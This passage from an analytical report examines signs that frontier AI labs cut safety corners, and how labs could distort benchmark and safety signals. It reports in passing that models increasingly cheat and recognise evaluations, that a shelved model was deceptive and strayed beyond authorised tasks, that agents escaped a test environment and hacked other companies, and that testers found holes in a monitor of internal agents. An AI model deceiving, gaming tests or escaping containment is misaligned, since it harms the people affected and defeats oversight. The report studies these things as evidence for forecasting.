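Another widely repeated figure has even less support. *Racing Dynamics*, from the same wiki, quotes RAND as finding that competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations by 40–60% since 2023. It is unclear which RAND study, if any, contains this estimate. The page describes the estimate as consistent with its own table, but that table lists cuts of 68–87% and cites the wiki itself as its source. Neither the estimate nor the table is well enough sourced to use in a nowcast.

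According to the same wiki, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo after Google's Gemini 3 topped several leaderboards in November 2025. Some employees reportedly asked to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, but OpenAI kept the schedule short because of competitive pressure. If so, OpenAI was racing, but it was cutting corners on safety only if the employees wanted the extra time for safety work. They may have wanted it to improve the product.

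Outside testers sometimes publish how much time they had. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it ten business days of access for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to tell whether that was too short, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. More days with the same tasks would probably not have established one, since METR said it needed to develop more hard tasks.

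Models are also getting harder to test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models cheat more and are learning to recognise evaluations. A lab that tested every model for the same ten days might therefore learn less from each round, although its schedule would look unchanged.

A lab may also wait a long time before releasing a model because a government asked it to. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its newest model to allow for safety evaluations, according to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* in the newsletter AISN. An outsider who saw only the dates could mistake the government's caution for OpenAI's.

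### Late and missing system cards

Three disputes over missing documents arose in early 2025. OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, before its system card was ready. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, notes that OpenAI rated the underlying model "medium" risk and promised to publish the details later. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In April, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1.

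*Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, followed with a six-page model card three weeks later, and published a detailed report in late June. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that the release was "experimental" and so exempt from its usual documentation. OpenAI also relied on a label it had chosen itself, saying it published nothing on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

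A late model card is poor evidence of late testing, because the lab may have finished every test on time and been slow to write up the results. If the lab promised to publish the card at release, it has still broken a commitment on disclosure. A card published on time can also describe rushed tests.

A late or missing card is the easiest sign to count, because the release and the card both have public dates. Three disputes aren't enough to calculate a rate, which also requires deciding which releases needed a card and counting those that had their documents on time. A missing card should also mean more now than in 2025, because a large developer that skips one may be violating California's SB 53 as well as breaking a promise.

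### Looser policies

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and commit each company to testing whether its models are approaching them. When a company revises its policy, anyone who has saved the old version can see exactly what changed, but it is harder to find out why.

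OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework is the most discussed example. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that it no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change may not be a cut corner, since a company might drop a risk from one policy because another covers it or because the danger turned out smaller than expected. The new framework also let OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirmed the risk had changed and announced the adjustment. That clause is unusually direct evidence that rivals matter to the company's safety decisions, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has used the permission.

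Unannounced changes to safety frameworks deserve more suspicion than announced ones. *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that OpenAI removed a provision from the framework that month without listing the removal among the changes. This may have been an oversight, but a company trying to hide the removal would also have left it off the list.

The timing of a policy change can also look suspicious. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The fourth, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed which insider threats one of its security standards had to cover. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic may have changed the rule because it couldn't comply in time. But people also tend to find flaws in a rule when they are about to apply it for the first time, so the dates alone are weak evidence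 of cut corners.

A lab can also weaken a policy without editing it, by being slow to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. Comparing versions of the policy would not reveal this. Anthropic may have been slow to reach that conclusion in 2026, if METR was right to suspect that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### Departures from safety teams

By the wiki's count, more than 25 senior people left OpenAI in 2024, and the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts that Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, said he had disagreed with its leadership over safety strategy. A stated reason like Leike's is much better evidence of cut corners than the number of departures,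 which includes people who had nothing to do with safety.

Researchers leave for better pay, to start companies or because they are tired. To tell whether a safety team is losing people unusually fast, an analyst would need to compare its turnover rate with that of the rest of the lab, and labs don't publish these rates. If a team of 50 lost ten people in a year, its 20% turnover would mean little if the rest of the lab also lost 20%.

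Even former employees may not know whether their lab cut corners on safety. One former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether the promised work had been done.

### Compute for safety, and a check that Anthropic dropped

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem its Superalignment team was working on. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount. A numerical promise is easy to check in principle, but in this case the evidence had to come from people inside the company.

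Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one lab can't establish a trend. Even a falling share would be ambiguous, because if it fell from 8% to 6% while total research compute quadrupled, safety work would get three times as much compute as before.

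The share of compute that goes to safety also depends on what counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish their compute split every two weeks and have auditors verify it. They classify any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, and concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Counting such mixed work as safety instead could raise a lab's safety share without any change in how it uses its compute.

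Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That would be enough to verify a large shift, such as their example of capabilities research falling from 66% of compute to 20%, but probably not to detect a drop in safety's share from 6% to 5%.

METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, which could have tested the 6% figure. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September, while METR's staff were still at the company, so the public has no outside verification of the number.

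A lab could drop such a check for innocent reasons, since sorting thousands of jobs into two vague categories takes a lot of staff time and the records reveal what the lab is working on. But a lab with an embarrassing number would also want to drop it. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence about its safety spending, but good evidence that outsiders can't rely on access that a company is free to withdraw. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor metrics such as this one. If it does, they could complete the check.

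### Several signs at once

Two signs are better evidence than one if they are independent. With the same invented rates, both would appear in 49% of the releases with cut corners and 9% of the others. That is 9.8 releases and 7.2 releases out of 100, so the chance of cut corners rises to

9.8 ÷ (9.8 + 7.2) = 58%

Signs often have a common cause, however. If a company moves a launch forward to coincide with a conference, testing may be shorter and the system card late. Suppose that half the time, whatever caused the first sign also causes the second. Among releases that show the first sign, the second then appears in 85% of those where the company cut corners and 65% of the others. The chance that the company cut corners on a release showing both signs is 11.9 ÷ (11.9 + 15.6), or only 43%.

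News coverage creates the same problem. Semafor, City AM and Windows Central all wrote about OpenAI's shorter tests, but they were repeating one Financial Times story. An analyst who counted the articles separately would count the same eight people several times.

An analyst who checks enough signs is also likely to find one even when no corners were cut. With five independent signs, a release with no cut corners would still show at least one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Learning that a release showed at least one of the five should raise the chance of cut corners only from 20% to 23%. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the signs in advance and reporting the ones that didn't appear. In this example, one sign that appears and one that doesn't cancel out, leaving the chance at 20%.

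### Models that labs held back

Labs have also slowed down for safety to their own disadvantage. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

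A lab that cared only about speed would have been less likely to hold the model back. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to do so. The interruption was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use the results.

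The two to three days measure the delay's benefit to the world, but they are a poor measure of how seriously Anthropic takes safety. What the company expected to lose by delaying is a better measure.

OpenAI also paused training in July 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so it is weaker evidence of caution than a delay with no incident behind it. The same article describes a petition for an international way to slow AI development, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. It cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone. The signatures are good evidence that employees feel this pressure, but they don't show that anyone skipped a test.

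These delays don't show how carefully the labs tested the models they did release. Labs also have more reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety than that they shortened a test, so a simple count of public cases would make them look more careful than they are. Leaks bias the count in the opposite direction, because an employee is more likely to contact a reporter about a skipped test than about a thorough one.

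### What safety scorecards measure

Several organisations grade labs on safety, but a nowcaster still needs to weigh individual signs of cut corners. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scores the written policies of twelve developers. The median score is about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. Because these scores measure commitments, a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy and keep that score even if it broke every promise in the policy.

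An August 2025 study, summarised in *Lab Behavior & Industry*, came closer to measuring conduct by scoring 16 companies on whether they had kept voluntary commitments they made to the White House. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. But the study relied on companies' disclosures, so a company that did good work without disclosing it could score as badly as one that did none. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of them probably have decent security but prefer not to describe it publicly because the details could help thieves.

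OpenAI also got full marks for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The study came out four months after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut its testing time. A company can carry out the kind of testing it promised and still give the testers only a few days.

Scorecards are better at recording changes in policy. The nonprofit SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9, mainly because the company had moved away from precisely defined thresholds. The downgrade usefully records one of the signs, but it provides little information about how Anthropic tests its models.

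Measuring conduct requires someone to examine the safety work directly. METR and Redwood Research did some of this in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The vulnerabilities may have been ordinary mistakes rather than cut corners. A scorecard that deducted points for them would also penalise OpenAI for letting the testers in, since a lab that refused would lose no points.

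## How labs could distort the signals

Once investors or regulators act on a nowcast, labs have a reason to influence the numbers that go into it.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of an AI leaderboard, opens with this sentence. Most people know Goodhart's law in a simpler form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

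The Lucas critique comes from a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas. People take current policy into account when they make decisions, so the relationships in past data depend partly on that policy. A new policy will change people's decisions and therefore the relationships, so economists can't rely on those relationships to predict the new policy's effects.

Goodhart's original sentence covers both problems, but the popular version is about the measure itself. A lab that trains a model on close copies of a benchmark's questions has gamed the measure, because the same score now reflects less ability. The Lucas critique applies even when every score is accurate. Suppose a regulator uses a simple version of Mehta's index and orders extra audits whenever a lab's best score rises by more than 5 ECI points in a quarter. A lab with a model 8 points better than its last one could release a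 version 4 points better now and the full model next quarter. Both scores would be correct, but a nowcast that assumed the usual gap between internal and public models would be wrong.

A constant distortion does little harm to an estimate of pace:

reported pace = true pace + growth in exaggeration

A lab that always exaggerates by 3 points still shows the right pace, but if it only starts doing so this quarter, a true gain of 3.5 points looks like 6.5. A nowcast would then show the pace nearly doubling.

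### Manipulation, selective disclosure and drift

Deliberate manipulation means making a figure misleading on purpose, for example by testing one model and selling another. Selective disclosure means publishing only the flattering results, all of which may be true. Innocent drift means that what a number measures changes without anyone intending it, as may have happened to Google Flu Trends when Google changed its search engine.

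Benchmarks drift when their questions spread across the web and end up in training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of them before. A lab may not know this has happened. An outsider sees only the inflated score and can't easily tell which of the three causes produced it. The cause matters because a fine could deter manipulation but wouldn't prevent drift.

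### Who a lab wants to impress

Investors, customers and recruits like a lab that seems to be improving quickly, but a lab close to a threshold for stricter regulation would prefer to look slower. A lab might want its rivals to think it is so far ahead that they give up, or far enough behind that they don't hurry. Appearing to be ahead can instead make rivals speed up, as when the Soviet Union's boasts about its missiles helped provoke an American build-up.

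Public statements reach all these audiences at once, which limits how far a lab can tailor them, but emphasis can still vary. For example, Anthropic's IPO filing made dramatic acceleration sound closer than its August 2026 risk report had. The difference may have had causes other than tailoring, since more than two months had passed and a company going public has to warn investors about risks. Still, an analyst who read only the filing would have got a different impression of the pace from one who read only the report.

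Safety signals are simpler because almost every audience prefers a lab that looks careful. An analyst can at least guess that errors in a lab's account of its safety work will tend to make the lab look more careful than it is.

### What each signal costs to fake

Nobody has measured the cost of faking these signals, so the order below, from cheapest to most expensive, is a judgement:

| Signal | To look faster | To look slower |
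|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Post jobs the lab doesn't mean to fill | Recruit privately |
| Release dates | Split one upgrade into several | Wait, and lose sales |
| Scores a lab reports itself | Pick the best version, settings and tests | Publish nothing |
| Outsiders' scores on public tests | Train on similar problems | Hold back or weaken the model |
| Headcount | Pay people the lab doesn't need | Use contractors |
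| Outsiders' scores on withheld tests | Usually requires real ability | Hold back or weaken the model |
| Working compute | Build or rent data centres | Rent through other companies |

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $3.8 billion, so no lab would build one just to mislead analysts. Announcing an order is much cheaper, because the lab can shrink or cancel it later. Hiding compute is also much cheaper than faking it, since the user of a data centre is often secret.

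The signals that are hardest to fake aren't always the most useful. Compute is very hard to fake, but it is a poor guide to whether progress sped up this quarter. A lab's own benchmark scores are a much better guide, but they are far easier to distort. In Buhai's theory, labs also choose when to go silent, so even a gap in the data may be deliberate.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which later shortened its name to Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Ignoring ties, the scores translate into votes as follows:

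chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's score − own score) ÷ 400))

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had privately tested many unnamed versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta had 27 versions on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

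Picking the best of many scores raises the published score even if every vote is honest. If the versions' scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best one will on average beat the mean by

1.54σ with 10 versions, 1.87σ with 20, and 2.25σ with 50

The dispute is mainly about the size of σ. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic above, these gains imply spreads of about 65, 27 and 5 points. Random noise in 3,000 votes would by itself produce a spread of roughly 5 points, so Arena's figure fits versions that are nearly identical. The larger figures could be right only if the versions really differ.

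Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. The margins for the other pair also overlap slightly. The experiment shows that a developer can gain several places by luck, but it is too small to show how much labs typically gain.

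Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help a lab find its best model. This is fair if the winning version is better in general and is the one the lab releases, but a version can also win because it suits Arena's voters. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions modelled on the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so Arena is right that this doesn't prove an equal gain on the leaderboard. The result is still worrying for a nowcast because one score doubled while general ability barely changed.

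### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in a leaderboard after customising it to appeal to the human voters. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Meta's launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". The label was accurate, but few readers would have realised that they couldn't download the model with that score.

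The experimental version took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Within days the leaderboard added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) cautions that score differences between models were often marginal, so the drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality.

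Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. His admission is strong evidence that something was wrong, but he may not have known the details.

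An index of many benchmarks would have been harder to distort. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. The gap between that rank and second place on the leaderboard would have been a good reason to look closer.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Scores from private tests count as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. These new votes correct for luck in the private score, but not for gains from tailoring a model to the voters. Labs can still test several versions privately and withhold the results.

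### SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can become misleading without anyone cheating. Labs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, as a headline measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer usefully measured the best models. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that one of its models didn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in about 59% of them. Many of the flawed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its rivals', had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

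Memorised solutions raise the score, while faulty tests lower it. If a correct answer failed on all of the roughly 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. An analyst could see rapid progress while models were memorising the problems, then a plateau as they reached the faulty ones, even if real ability had risen steadily.

### How economists caught distorted statistics

Governments have had reasons to distort their figures for much longer than AI labs have, and economists have found ways to check those figures against data the governments don't control.

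In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night. Lights tend to increase as an economy grows, and a statistics office can't alter the satellite data. Martínez found that the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. His estimates suggest that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, true growth of 3% would be reported as about 4%. The gap remained after he tested many other reasons why lights might relate to growth differently in autocracies.

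His method needed data on more than 180 countries. With only a handful of frontier labs, a similar comparison would have far too few cases to detect a 35% exaggeration.

The study of Argentina is easier to copy. After the government interfered with the national statistics agency in 2007, many people stopped believing its inflation figures. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation calculated from these prices was close to the official rate. In Argentina, it was nearly three times the official rate. The other four countries make the result convincing because they show that supermarket prices normally track official inflation. A tester could do the same with AI by giving every lab's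 models the same new test, which no lab has seen, and looking for a lab whose published scores exceed its new scores by much more than other labs' do.

Independent data can also show that doubted figures are at least partly reliable. Many economists have doubted China's GDP figures. In *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel (2021) used other countries' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials can't alter. They looked for the Chinese statistics that best matched the ups and downs in this trade and built an index from eight of them, leaving out GDP. They concluded that Chinese statistics had generally become more reliable over time, but that reported GDP had been suspiciously smooth since 2013 and added little information to the other series. This kind of check tests whether figures rise and fall at the right times, but it is much less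 able to show that the average growth rate is correct.

### What the defences miss

Comparing unrelated signals works well against a distortion that affects only one of them, as with Llama 4, but it fails when the same cause affects them all. If labs train heavily on coding problems, every coding benchmark will rise together, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The comparison can also make an honest lab look suspicious because its model is better at some things than others.

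Withheld tests make memorising the answers harder, but they are difficult to keep secret because testing a model that runs only on a lab's own servers requires sending the questions there. Funding can also compromise a test. OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Outsiders therefore can't treat the score as a result on an unseen test, although access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

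A lab can also learn what a secret test rewards without seeing it. Dave and colleagues simulated six developers whose models competed on 13 benchmarks. The developers never saw how each benchmark weighted skills such as reasoning, coding and safety, but they could adjust their guesses about the weights after every score. Keeping the tests secret narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The simulation used invented customers, so it shows only that the problem is possible. Secrecy helps even less against a lab that wants to look slow, because the lab can always submit a model that performs below its best.

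Auditors can examine internal models and records, but only those their agreement covers. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, had important evidence redacted. Auditors also need time, so an annual audit could confirm a nowcast's past estimates without helping much with the current one.

Penalties deter a lab only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

If auditors catch one false report in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter false reports. Arena's penalty for submitting the wrong model is removal until a retest, which may matter less to a lab than a week of good publicity. Penalties for false statements also don't deter selective disclosure, because everything the lab published was true. To address this, Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions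 a developer can test at once. This wouldn't cover tests that labs run on their own computers.

### Why rivals may not believe a warning

If labs can distort signals, other labs have reason to doubt true ones. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, applies this to warnings of danger. It models two competing labs, each with a private system that can detect an approaching AI risk. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning has to consider that its rival may be exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

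A small calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows how quickly this suspicion destroys the value of a warning. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that its rival would certainly warn of a real one:

| How often the rival would warn without a real danger | Chance the danger is real, after a warning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row the warning carries no information at all, even if the rival happens to be telling the truth.

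The paper's first main result is that labs can get stuck with thresholds for action that are too high, because each fears losing its position if it responds to a lower level of risk. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The second is that a lab that selects its evidence to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A nowcast by an independent group could help a little, because the group isn't competing with the labs, but only if rivals can check its data and don't suspect that one lab shaped them.

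Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes both sides more worried but does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first. If a lab thinks its system is safer than its rival's, the disaster gives it more reason to hurry, because losing to that rival looks more dangerous than before. In this model, a disaster slows the race only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as by making labs liable for harm.

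### Whether publishing a nowcast would calm a race

The effect of telling rivals about each other depends on what they learn. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its spending on safety, and

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

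where m is how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, state 1 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

When capabilities become public, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, and states that turn out to be close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger unless m, the decisiveness of a lead, is high, so public information is usually safer than each state knowing only its own capability. It is hard to say whether m is high for frontier AI. Labs improve their models partly by scaling up known methods, which suggests that a lead is fairly decisive, but the lab with the top ECI score has changed often, which suggests that a lead is less decisive.

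Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how quickly rivals learn that one of them has stopped. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Once

percentage gain in profit from continuing ≤ risk of disaster

over the same short period, a firm will stop if its rival has. If each can see the other stop immediately, neither goes past this point. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind long before its rival responded.

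However, faster news can make it harder for firms to stop early. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that never stops. If trust is low, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can lead each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped rather than stop first. Only much faster news makes stopping early stable again.

A public nowcast would be slow by this standard. New ECI records have been coming about every six weeks, and for months a lab that had stopped development would look like one between releases. The model also includes no false alarms, whereas a nowcast that detects changes quickly will raise many. A mistaken report that a rival had sped up could end restraint that was working.

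Published estimates can also become targets. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to use it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors started to expect 14 ECI points a year, a lab that fell behind might feel it had to catch up.

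A published estimate of the industry's overall pace would probably do little to intensify a race, because labs already watch one another's public scores closely. Governments know less, so it would be more useful to them. Estimates of which lab has the best unreleased model are riskier. They would give rivals new information and would often be wrong. They would also matter most when the labs were closely matched, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information does the most harm. Publishers could reduce the risk by leaving out such rankings and giving a wide range for the overall pace. They should be especially careful to avoid overestimates like those behind the missile gap.
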